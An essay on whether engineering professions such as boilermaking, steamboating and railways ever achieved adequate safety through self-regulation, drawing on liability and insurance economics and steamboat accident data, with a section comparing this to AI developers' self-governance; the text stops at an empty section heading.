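# Did engineering professions ever achieve adequate safety without external regulation?

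## The question and the terms it needs

In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body, published a 114-page book of rules for building steam boilers. Engineers had written the rules, but ASME had no power to make boilermakers follow them. Governments gave the rules legal force. By ASME's own count, 49 of the 50 American states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code by law. State officials also took on enforcement, and in 1919 a group of chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Two years later Carl Myers of Ohio, who had led the group, described the board as "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee".

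In many industries, the people who build or run a dangerous technology write their own safety rules and check, with more or less rigour, that they follow them. Some have also said that they need nobody else to do this. Whether they were ever right depends partly on the history and partly on how we define "safe enough" and "without outside regulation", which can each mean several things. The question has become practical again because the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems also largely decide whether those systems are safe to release.

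### Rules, inspectors and lawsuits

Ogus (1997) points out in *Self-Regulation* that the term literally covers anything a firm does voluntarily, including setting internal quality rules. Lawyers use it more narrowly to mean a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that makes firms behave differently than they would if each simply followed the market. A similar meaning is useful for engineering safety, where self-regulation is a set of safety rules that an industry or profession writes and applies to itself without legal compulsion. A single company's rules for itself are a limiting case and deserve separate attention, because no colleague or competitor has standing to complain when the company breaks them.

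A voluntary standard is a written technical rule that firms may adopt or ignore unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. ASME's *Standards & Certification FAQ* states that the society "cannot force any manufacturer, inspector, or installer" to follow its standards, which become mandatory only through business contracts or regulations. A standard can be legally voluntary and still leave a manufacturer little choice, if all its customers insist on the ASME stamp. Government regulators may also help write voluntary standards. ASME requires a balance of interests on its committees, and it lists insurers and government regulatory agencies among those interests, alongside manufacturers and users.

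Private inspection is the examination of equipment by an association or insurer that has no legal power to stop its use. The inspector can write an unfavorable report, and the insurer can cancel the policy, but an owner willing to go uninsured can keep using the equipment. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce after the harm occurs.

External regulation means safety rules backed by a public authority that can inspect, forbid or punish. Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, similarly describe regulation as rules with consequences attached, aimed at preventing misconduct by businesses and other organisations and enforced mainly by specialised agencies. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation as alternative means of controlling accident risks. The most obvious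 difference is that a regulator can act on a cracked boiler plate before the boiler explodes, whereas a court ordinarily acts only afterwards.

### Where "external" begins

These arrangements form a scale, which runs from the builder's conscience to an official who can close the plant.

| Who holds the builder to the rule | What a careless builder faces |
|---|---|
| The builder alone | Guilt, and the builder's own losses |
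| A professional body or trade association | Criticism, loss of a certificate, expulsion |
| Customers | Lost orders, or a claim for breach of contract |
| Insurers | Higher premiums, or no cover |
| Courts | Damages, once someone has suffered harm |
| A public inspector | A fine or an order to repair or shut down, possibly before any accident |

The order runs from closest to the builder to closest to the state, and is only a rough guide to strength. An insurer may put more pressure on a factory that cannot operate without its cover than a court that injured workers seldom use, and a public inspectorate with four inspectors for a whole country may put hardly any.

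A single scale also misses the distinction between autonomy from government and legal force, which Ogus treats separately. In autonomy, rules range from those private to a firm or group to those approved by a minister or public authority. In legal force, they range from purely voluntary standards, through norms that members enforce by ostracism and codes that apply unless the firm can show it met the goal in another way, to rules with full legal sanctions. The boiler code's authorship is largely private, but the code has full legal force wherever a state has adopted it. The fact that an industry wrote its own rules is therefore not evidence that it kept itself safe without outside help.

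Courts are the hardest case for the definition. A judge who orders a company to pay damages is using the state's power, and the contracts that customers and insurers rely on would be worth much less without judges to enforce them. Political scientists call the government power behind a voluntary arrangement the "shadow of hierarchy". Eckert and Héritier (2007) define it as the credible threat of legislation, executive intervention or court rulings, which groups courts with ministries.

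The answer depends on whether "external regulation" includes the courts. If it does, an industry that took care for fear of lawsuits did not achieve safety alone, and the answer is very probably no, since no industrial country has done without courts. If external regulation requires a specialised agency that writes rules and sends inspectors, lawsuits are part of the ordinary legal background, like property and contract, and the answer is open. The narrower definition is more informative, provided that one also considers how much fear of lawsuits contributed to safety.

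### Three tests of adequate safety

We can judge whether safety was adequate by the accident rate, its trend, and whether builders took the cheap precautions they knew about, though these tests can give different results.

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of machines in use as well as the number of accidents. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports more than 2,000 American boiler explosions in the society's first decade, the 1880s, and some 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. If all 100,000 had been in use throughout the decade, there would have been about two explosions a year for every thousand boilers. The true rate must have been higher because the number of boilers was still growing. Annual explosions increased from 159 in 1880 to an average of more than 200 over the decade, but the number of boilers also increased. Without a figure for how many were in use in 1880,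 nobody can say whether the individual boiler was becoming more or less dangerous.

Both tests are much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident at a plant is *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* plant-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A clean record over 1,000 plant-years therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one accident in 330 plant-years. In an industry with 400 plants, that would still allow more than one serious accident a year. A spotless record in a young industry may therefore reflect either safety or too short a period of operation.

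The precaution test depends on what builders knew, what it would have cost to act, and whether they acted, so it does not need a long series. An American court applied it in 1932 to two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which had been towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an abridgement of the opinion for economics students, gives the facts. Four other tows had taken shelter on the way. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* went on, and they missed an evening forecast of stronger winds because the only radio receivers on board belonged to crew members and did not work. A reliable set cost little, yet only one towing line supplied its tugs with them. The owners had done what most of the trade did, but the court still held them liable, on the ground that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting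 new devices.

The opinion contains no figures for losses in coastwise towing. If such losses had been rare and falling, the trade would have met the standards for rate and trend but still failed the one for precautions. Conversely, the builders of a new technology may take every known precaution and still kill people at a very high rate.

The precaution test is probably the most useful of the three for judging self-regulation, because better steel or a richer public can reduce accidents whoever is in charge, but the builder decides whether to leave out a cheap safeguard. Its weakness is hindsight, since the missing device always looks obvious after an accident. The court in the tug case partly addressed this by pointing to the one line that had fitted radios before the storm, because what the most careful firm already does is fair evidence of what the others could have done.

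### The counterfactual problem

An industry that passes all three tests without a public inspector might not have done as well in a country where no inspector could ever come. Governments eventually regulated almost every technology that killed people in large numbers, and firms could often see that regulation was coming. Most historical cases are therefore of self-regulation under threat, followed by regulation. The question strictly asks about self-regulation free of any threat, which hardly occurs. Even the boiler code doesn't qualify, because Massachusetts had published boiler laws in 1908, as ASME's *140 Years and Counting* records, three years before the society formed its code committee.

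The threat of regulation seems to matter a good deal. Ogus cites research on advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulatory bodies began to enforce their rules aggressively only when they saw a danger of public intervention. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier's study of environmental self-regulation in two European industrial sectors, likewise concludes that the threat of legislation makes firms willing to regulate themselves. But once the firms had headed off the law, government pressure on them was weak, and the two sectors performed differently because their market incentives differed, so a threat can start a scheme without sustaining it.

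Legislatures did not choose which industries to regulate at random either, so a simple comparison of regulated and unregulated industries is unreliable. Coglianese and Kagan note that oil spills and industrial accidents do not automatically produce new rules. The cost of a rule falls on a few firms that can lobby against it, while the benefit is spread thinly over a public that finds it hard to organise. An industry may therefore have no regulator because it is safe or because it has political influence. A regulated industry was not necessarily unsafe beforehand, because some industries have welcomed rules that kept out their competitors. When a legislature acts straight after an exceptionally bad year, accidents will probably fall the next year even if the law has no effect.

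Nobody can observe the missing case, so the evidence has to come from substitutes, each with its own limitations. Economic theory can show when a firm that cares only about profit would still take proper care, but not how often real industries met those conditions. Long-run accident records measure harm directly, and a sharp change in the year a law took effect suggests that the law made a difference, although new materials and changing habits also affect accident rates. Insurers have reason to keep good records because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but their records cover only owners who bought insurance, and these owners may already have been more careful than others.

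Changes in liability law come nearest to an experiment, particularly when one state changes its law and a neighbouring state does not. They isolate the effect of lawsuits but don't show what inspectors would have added. Comparing members of a voluntary scheme with firms outside it can show whether members behave better, but firms choose whether to join, and a firm with a poor record may most want to be seen as a member. A close study of one organisation can reveal how pressure reaches a plant manager, but it rests on a single case. Disaster inquiries can often compel testimony and reveal that engineers knew of a fault and kept quiet, but they examine only failures, since nobody holds an inquiry when a self-regulator prevents an accident.

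### The claim about artificial intelligence

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Besides judging what other people might do with the system, the developer must judge whether it will behave as intended when nobody is checking it, a task that boilermakers never had.

The claim at issue is that a developer can make, test and certify such a product itself and that the result will be adequately safe. OpenAI takes this approach in the 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which tests and safeguards it will apply before training or releasing a model. Under OpenAI's, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. No one outside the company has to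 agree, and the company can rewrite the rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had conceded the rules were out of date and was rewriting them by August 2026.

Few people defend the claim in its pure form. American federal policy comes fairly close. In September 2026, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, President Donald Trump invited technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact that he called "almost a constitution". The developers' position is more mixed. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements while promising to build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". It has also published a separate document (OpenAI 2026) that it says explains how its practices fit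 emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union.

Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. A federal agency supervises that authority, so a faithful copy would sit well towards the public end of the scale. Anthropic and OpenAI are also using third-party audit more, meaning a check of a firm's safety practice by a body the firm does not control, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

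The three tests are hard to apply to AI. The most capable systems are too new to have a long accident record, and the worst accidents that people fear from them would be rare, so any judgement of their safety has to rest mostly on precautions. But the list of known precautions is unsettled. In aviation and nuclear power, operators write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors is difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

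## The theory of when liability, insurance and reputation are enough

A firm that cares only about profit will still pay for a precaution if an accident would cost it enough. Whether it would depends on who bears the loss, and economists have studied this for courts, insurers and public opinion. In 1984, Shavell compared liability with regulation on four factors: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run.

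### What the owner stands to lose

Suppose a factory boiler explosion would do $100,000 of damage, all of it to people other than the factory's owner. A yearly inspection costs $300 and cuts the chance of an explosion from 1 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent. Expected damage falls from $1,000 a year to $200, so the inspection is worth $800 a year to society.

The owner does a different sum. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that the owner counts only the damages that he expects to pay. For a single yes-or-no precaution, this means that the owner takes it when

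*c* < Δ*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *c* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*p* the resulting fall in the probability of an accident, *q* the chance that victims sue, *h* the harm and *y* the owner's assets. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y* because nobody can collect more than the owner has.

| The owner's position | Expected bill after an explosion | Yearly gain from inspecting |
|---|---|---|
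| Can pay in full, certain to face a lawsuit | $100,000 | $800 |
| Has $10,000, certain to face a lawsuit | $10,000 | $80 |
| Can pay in full, 30% chance of a lawsuit | $30,000 | $240 |
| Has $60,000, 50% chance of a lawsuit | $30,000 | $240 |

Only the first owner inspects, because spending $300 is worthwhile only if the expected bill exceeds $37,500. The owner in the last row would inspect if a lawsuit were certain, even with only $60,000 in assets, or if he could pay in full, even with only a 50 per cent chance of a lawsuit. With both limits, his expected bill is $30,000, which is too low. An industry can therefore look fairly solvent and fairly exposed to lawsuits and still skip a precaution worth more than twice its cost.

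Lawyers call an owner who cannot pay for the harm he might cause "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) writes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Large firms can be judgment-proof too if their accidents are large enough. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and may also build a plant it would not have built if it had to bear the full risk.

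Other problems can prevent lawsuits. A lung cancer might come from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes, and it may take decades to develop. Sometimes the harm is spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worth suing. Shavell thinks these problems are minor for ordinary accidents, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's garage, but serious for many health and environmental risks.

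Poor firms have slightly more incentive to take care than the table suggests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews two complications. One, noticed by the economist Randolph Beard, is that limited assets make safety slightly cheaper, because victims can't take money that a firm has already spent on care. This is worth about 60 cents a year to the owner with $10,000, and it generally matters little when accidents are rare.

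Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric add a more substantial complication. The owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If the owner with $10,000 also expected future profits worth $30,000, an explosion would cost him $40,000 and the inspection would be worth $320 to him, just enough to justify paying for it. But the effect reverses when a firm is more likely to fail through poor trading than through an accident, because safety spending makes that failure more likely. The firm then takes even less care than the judgment-proof calculation implies.

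An owner's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. The table assumes strict liability, under which an owner pays for any accident he causes. Under the more common negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the courts require. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that either rule leads a solvent owner who is sure to be sued to take the right amount of care, provided that the courts set the standard correctly. Negligence gives weakly motivated owners a somewhat stronger incentive, because inspecting removes all of their liability instead of four-fifths of it. The owner with $10,000 gains $100 from inspecting instead of $80, and the owner with a 30 per cent chance of a lawsuit gains exactly $300, which leaves him indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

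But negligence has its own gap, because a careful owner pays for none of the $200 of expected damage that an inspected boiler still causes each year. If the boiler earns $400 a year before the $300 cost of inspection, he makes a profit of $100 while society loses $100 overall. A voluntary code has the same gap if it covers how members should run a boiler but not whether they should run one there at all.

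### Where a public rule does worse

Ordering everyone to inspect would reach the many owners who don't do so despite the threat of lawsuits, but it would ignore differences between boilers that the owners know about and the authority does not. Suppose some boilers stand in isolated sheds and could do only $25,000 of damage. Inspecting one of these is worth $200 and costs $300. A rule covering every boiler wastes $100 on each isolated one and gains $500 on each dangerous one whose owner would otherwise not have inspected it, so the rule is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than five isolated boilers for each such dangerous one.

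Shavell's own numerical example has the same structure. Firms differ in how much harm they could cause, from $10,000 to $100,000, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. The best uniform rule requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer half and too little for the rest. Liability alone does better than this rule if firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a lawsuit. It still does better at $70,000 and 65 per cent, but the rule does better at $60,000 and 50 per cent.

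Shavell puts more emphasis on combining liability with regulation. In the two cases where liability beats the uniform rule, combining it with a lower legal minimum of $70 or $76 works better than either alone. The minimum raises spending only at the firms that could do the least harm (below about $13,000 in the first case and $31,000 in the second), and the others spend more than the minimum because they fear having to pay damages. In the basic version of the model, liability is enough by itself only if every firm can pay damages in full and is certain to be sued. Few real industries meet both conditions, so on these assumptions the usual question is how much regulation to add.

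The model leaves out administrative cost, which Shavell counts in liability's favour because lawsuits cost money only after an accident. Inspected boilers would explode once every 500 boiler-years, so if each explosion led to a lawsuit costing $10,000 in lawyers and court time, the average cost would be $20 per boiler per year. A public inspectorate has to check boilers whether or not they explode, and checks costing more than $500 a boiler would use up the entire gain. Regulation can have the advantage, however, when the authority knows more about a risk than firms do, particularly if understanding it takes medical or ecological expertise that they lack. An owner who wrongly believes that his boiler cannot explode sees no reason to inspect it, however rich he is.

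Schwartzstein and Shleifer give a different argument for public standards, which applies even if firms pay all the damages they owe. The risk of litigation can discourage firms from innovations that would benefit society more than they would benefit the firm. A safety standard set in advance can reduce this risk if compliance limits liability or, in some situations, removes it. Firms may therefore want safety standards because complying with them gives protection in court.

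### What an insurer adds

If an insurer covers the full $100,000 and charges the expected loss, the premium is $1,000 a year for an uninspected boiler and $200 for an inspected one. An owner who spends $300 on the inspection then saves $800 on the premium, whether the owner has $10,000 or $1 million, so the private contract restores the full social incentive to inspect.

The owners who most need insurance with inspection have little reason to buy it. The owner with $10,000 expects to lose $100 a year without insurance, but would pay $500 with insurance and an inspection, mostly to protect other people. Shavell finds that owners who dislike risk buy no cover if their assets are below a certain level, and that judgment-proof owners who are indifferent to risk never buy it. A lender or a large customer could insist on cover by contract. Otherwise a legislature has to make it compulsory, and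 the arrangement then depends on public law even if private firms do all the inspecting. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such requirements can also keep people with few assets out of an activity.

Insurance can also make matters worse. If the insurer cannot tell which owners have inspected, it must charge them all the same, so an insured owner gains nothing by inspecting. This loss of care when someone else will bear the cost is called moral hazard. A solvent owner who used to inspect for fear of a lawsuit would stop, at a net cost to society of $500 a year. Insurance changes nothing for the owner with $10,000, because he was not inspecting before.

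A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder still pays, partly solves this problem. If it exceeds $37,500, inspection becomes worthwhile again even at a flat premium, but only for owners who have that much to lose. How bad moral hazard becomes depends largely on what the insurer can observe. Shavell expects insurers to limit it fairly well for physical safety devices, which they can verify cheaply, but much less well for conduct, such as how thoroughly a utility trains its operators.

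In a December 2025 article, Trout tries to establish when an insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer, though the article discusses failures at length. Trout first considers how far firms fall short of proper care before they buy insurance, whether because they are judgment-proof, expect a government bailout, are overconfident or are racing their competitors. Insurance can improve safety only by reducing this shortfall, so where there is none, it can only do harm. Trout then considers how hard the insurer will work to close the shortfall. Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can inspect firms, attach conditions to cover, refuse it, contest claims, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

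Trout can partly explain why insurers' effort on prevention varies. Insurers put more effort into a few large commercial clients than into thousands of small ones, because each inspection costs about the same but protects more money at a large client. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, have a better record than investor-owned companies, because the people who pay for prevention also collect the savings. Specialist insurers tend to do better than generalists. Competition can discourage prevention, because after one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a cheaper policy.

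Insurers can do little about some risks, however hard they try. When harm appears decades after the exposure, higher premiums come too late to change anyone's conduct, and the firm responsible may no longer exist. Insurers have no loss records from which to price a new kind of catastrophe, and many stay out of the market.

The most serious failure, in Trout's view, is that liability insurers can save money by defeating claims instead of preventing harm, because they pay only for claims that succeed. Suppose better legal tactics cost $100 per boiler and reduce the chance that a claim succeeds from 100 to 30 per cent. On an uninspected boiler they save $700, or $600 after their cost, while an inspection saves $500 after its cost. An insurer that had to choose would hire the lawyers, and boilers would explode as often as before. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm more reliably when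 liability is clear and strict, because lawyers then have less to argue about. Under negligence, a single dominant insurer could even prefer low industry standards if courts judge care by common practice, though the court in the tugboat case declined to do so. The framework rests on theory and collected cases and does not measure the size of these effects, so it shows little more than their direction.

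### Reputation that belongs to everyone

Customers and neighbours can punish a careless firm without going to court. This works best when the people at risk are the firm's own customers, who can pay less for a product they distrust. Trout's review finds that liability matters more when the victims are strangers, such as people living near a plant, because they don't buy from the firm and so can't withhold their business.

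Often the public cannot tell one firm from another, so firms share a reputation. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons" in 2001, by analogy with a common pasture that every farmer can overgraze. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) develops the idea. An accident at one chemical plant leads to protests, lost sales and new laws for all chemical firms, so a firm cannot protect itself from its competitors' mistakes merely by being careful.

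Suppose 50 firms own boilers and each loses $20,000 in business whenever any one of the boilers explodes. Inspecting its own boiler saves a firm an expected $160 a year in lost business, so reputation alone does not lead it to spend $300 on the inspection. The same inspection also saves each of the other 49 firms $160, which brings the group's total savings to $8,000. If all 50 inspect, each spends $300 and avoids $8,000 of expected losses. A firm that free rides by not inspecting while the rest do still avoids $7,840 and spends nothing, which leaves it $140 better off than if it had inspected.

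An agreement to inspect is harder to sustain if firms can leave whenever they like. If two firms agree to inspect, each gains $320 and spends $300, a profit of $20, and neither will leave if it expects the other to stop inspecting too. If a third joins, each gains $480 for its $300, a profit of $180. But any one of the three could leave, rely on the other two and gain $320 without spending anything. On these figures, a purely voluntary scheme of 50 firms shrinks to two. Lenox cites a more general result by Kathleen Segerson and Na Li Dawson, in which some firms stay in a scheme because they fear it would otherwise collapse, while the others benefit without contributing.

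A penalty of a little over $140 would keep every firm inspecting, but someone has to impose it. Lenox points out that competition law prevents an industry from boycotting firms that don't join or raising prices against them, and that members who dislike a penalty can resign. Expulsion therefore works only if membership gives firms something they would hate to lose, such as access to insurance or to important customers.

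If membership does carry such a benefit, the firms with the worst records gain the most from it. Outsiders may take membership as a sign of care, and a court may treat it as evidence that a firm was not negligent. When nobody checks applicants, these firms join in disproportionate numbers, a problem economists call adverse selection. Existing members can also let their standards slip, which is moral hazard again, but without an insurer. Lenox, drawing on work with King on the American chemical industry's safety programme, doubts that disapproval from fellow members can prevent either problem. Sociologists have been more hopeful about shame and professional norms, so the question has to be settled by evidence.

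Whether firms will inspect without a scheme depends largely on whether the public can identify the firm at fault. If the whole $1 million loss in the example fell on the firm whose boiler exploded, that firm would gain $8,000 a year from inspecting and would need no scheme. Publishing each firm's accident record might therefore achieve more than a code of conduct. The number of firms also matters, because if the same $1 million were divided equally among 26 firms or fewer, each would have enough reason to inspect without a scheme. This fits the finding in Trout's review that reputation protects safety less well as the number of competitors grows.

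Liability and reputation can also be enough together when neither is enough alone. The solvent owner with a 30 per cent chance of a lawsuit gains $240 from reduced liability and, as one of the 50 firms, another $160 from reputation. The total of $400 is enough.

### Acting before the legislature does

Firms may also inspect voluntarily to keep a legislature from requiring it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between an industry and the public, in which the industry moves first. People who want a law have to spend time and money organising to get one, so if the industry improves safety enough, a law would add too little to justify the campaign.

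In the example, a law requiring all 50 firms to inspect would be worth $40,000 a year to the public if none of them had been inspecting. If campaigning for the law costs the equivalent of $25,000 a year, the campaign is no longer worth running once 19 firms inspect voluntarily, because the law would then add only $24,800. The industry spends $5,700 instead of the $15,000 it would have spent under the law. The public gets $15,200 worth of safety without paying for a campaign, slightly more than the $15,000 it would have had left after a successful one. Both sides gain, as Maxwell and his colleagues show they will under certain conditions. Yet 31 boilers remain uninspected, and each of them costs society $500 a year.

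The amount of voluntary safety depends closely on how credible the threat is. The industry would need 38 inspections to prevent a campaign if organising cost $10,000, but none if it cost more than $40,000. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in the United States, where firms cut their toxic emissions more in states with larger conservation groups.

The free-rider problem remains in the model, since all 50 firms escape the law but only 19 pay to prevent it. The improvement also may not last, because reviving a disbanded campaign may cost more than continuing it would have, and the industry can then let some inspections lapse. Héritier found that government pressure weakened after firms had headed off legislation, which suggests that this risk is real.

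### What the evidence should show

If these accounts are right, making firms liable should reduce accidents mainly among firms that can pay damages and that victims can identify. It should do little to make small operators safer or to prevent diseases that appear decades later. Compulsory safety rules should bring the largest improvements among firms with few assets or little fear of lawsuits, and smaller improvements among large solvent firms that already had reason to take care. A large improvement among the solvent firms would suggest that they had misjudged the risk or were less exposed to lawsuits than they appeared.

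Insured equipment should be safer than uninsured equipment where insurers inspect it and act on what they find, but no safer, or even more dangerous, where they charge everyone the same. Comparisons between the two need care because the owners with the least to lose are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. Voluntary schemes should work best in industries with few firms, where outsiders check members' performance and expulsion harms a firm. Schemes that are open to all and have no checks should attract some of the worst performers, and their members' safety should improve no faster than that of other firms. Safety efforts should increase when a legislature threatens to act and decline once the threat passes.

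The calculations in the example include only money. They leave out professional duty, which engineers often claim makes them take precautions that a profit-seeking owner would refuse. That claim can be tested, because it implies that engineers will install cheap, known safeguards even in firms that face no serious threat from courts, insurers, customers or legislators.

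## Accident rates before and after compulsory rules for steamboats, railways and cars

Steamboats were the first American industry that the federal government regulated for safety. The historian John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) describes an industry that failed to make its boilers safe until federal regulation did so. In his account, boilers killed so many people that Congress, under pressure from engineers and scientists, gave up the idea that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety". But Burke relied on counts of explosions and deaths, which could have risen even if steamboats were becoming safer, because river traffic was growing enormously.

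Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, calculate explosions and deaths per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) from 1825 to 1860. Those miles rose from about 50 million a year to almost 2.8 billion. They agree with Burke that a law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions, but they dispute that the earlier system was out of control, because boats had been getting safer per mile from the beginning.

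Averaging their yearly rates, and multiplying the rates by the mileage to recover the number of explosions, gives this picture:

| Period | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 0.023 | 0.22 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60 (eight years) | 47 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

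Between the late 1820s and the late 1840s, the number of steamboat explosions quadrupled, but the explosion rate fell by four-fifths, so a passenger on any given trip became much safer. An engineer writing in Scientific American recalled that disasters "were constantly on the increase" before 1852, which was roughly true of the number of explosions but not of the rate.

The improvement was less steady than Langlois and his colleagues suggest. Nearly all of it came before 1840. During the 1840s the explosion rate hardly changed and the death rate rose somewhat, so progress had more or less stalled by the time Congress acted in 1852.

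### Low water, and a federal experiment

By about 1840 a western steamboat typically carried a battery of up to seven iron boilers, each some 32 feet long, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Flues carried heat through each boiler and had to stay covered with water. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. A boat that stopped for passengers kept its fires burning to save time raising steam again, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level dropped, the fire overheated the exposed metal, and the weakened boiler burst. A pump that rivermen called the "doctor" solved this problem by supplying water while the boat stood still.

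Engineers knew that boiler explosions were linked to low water, but not why. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people, and the Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water in a boiler does not break down into explosive hydrogen, that a boiler can burst without a sudden rise in pressure, and that water injected into very hot steam lowers the pressure instead of flashing into more steam.

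Langlois and his colleagues suggest that this kind of research may have done more for safety than the inspectors did. That would fit the theory about owners who misjudge a risk, but the evidence for it is weak. Apart from the version in the Institute's journal, only 500 copies of the report existed. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce was still blaming explosions partly on spray turning instantly to steam in an overheated boiler, which is very close to what Bache's team had disproved. The findings reached a wide readership only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. Most of the pre-1852 fall in the rate had happened by then. The regressions also contain no measure of research.

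Another explanation in the same paper is that boats came to have fewer owners, who then had more reason to supervise the crew. This does not fit the dates either. Groups of five or more owned 24 per cent of boats in 1830 and 32 per cent in 1840, the years of greatest improvement, and their share fell to 14 per cent only by 1860. The best explanation of the early gains is therefore probably what the historian Louis Hunter called "plodding progress", the small repairs and refinements that anonymous mechanics made, independently of any inspector, once boatbuilders had settled on a common design.

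### The law that changed little

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts the death toll at 81, the Senate committee at 120, and Langlois and his colleagues at 151. Estimates vary by a factor of nearly two even for this famous disaster, so the data on the number of explosions deserve more trust than the data on deaths.

Three months later, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed an inspector when an owner applied for one, and the owner paid the inspector $5. The inspector had to certify that in his opinion the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act prescribed no test or standard. Although this was formally external regulation, in practice it was close to private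 inspection by a man whose income depended on the owner.

In 1840 the Senate committee reported that some inspectors had signed certificates without going on board, taking the captain's word that all was well. The law had no penalty for this. The committee considered water pressure the only practicable way to test a boiler's strength. In this test, the inspector fills the boiler with water, pumps it above its working pressure and sees whether it holds. Since the law did not require the test, inspectors used it "seldom, if ever". The committee even thought that the Act's rule that captains open the safety valve at every stop could cause explosions, because doing so without pumping in more water lowered the water level faster.

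The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and it made crew members whose negligence cost lives guilty of manslaughter, with up to ten years' hard labour. Few victims sued, according to Langlois and colleagues, partly because of attitudes to lawsuits at the time and partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) counts nine criminal convictions before 1852, most of which ended in fines.

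The explosion rate more than halved between 1838 and 1839, just after the Act took effect, but Langlois and his colleagues found no significant effect in any version of their model once they allowed for the general downward trend. They are probably right, since 1838 was a bad year and the rate was likely to fall somewhat anyway. Still, the Senate committee granted that the Act had helped "in some degree", and the threat of a manslaughter charge may have made a few engineers more careful.

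Opponents of regulation had argued that owners would protect their own property and crews their own lives. The committee replied that owners worked through agents, whom they judged by their dividends. It added that insurance reduced the owners' risk "without abating that of the public", and that engineers who lived with danger every day stopped noticing it. These arguments anticipated much of the later economic theory.

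Engineers made some attempt to police themselves. US Deadly Events' *1848 — Aug 12, Steamer Edward Bates boiler explosion* records that after the *Edward Bates* exploded in August 1848, killing 28 people, a standing committee of the St. Louis Association of Steamboat Engineers went aboard within days to find the cause. The association could publish its findings but had no power to keep a bad boiler or a drunken engineer off the river. A bill before the U.S. Congress in the mid-1840s would have supplied some of that power by letting associated engineers elect an inspector from their own ranks, who would have had to pressure-test every boiler for at least half an hour.

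### The law that seems to have worked

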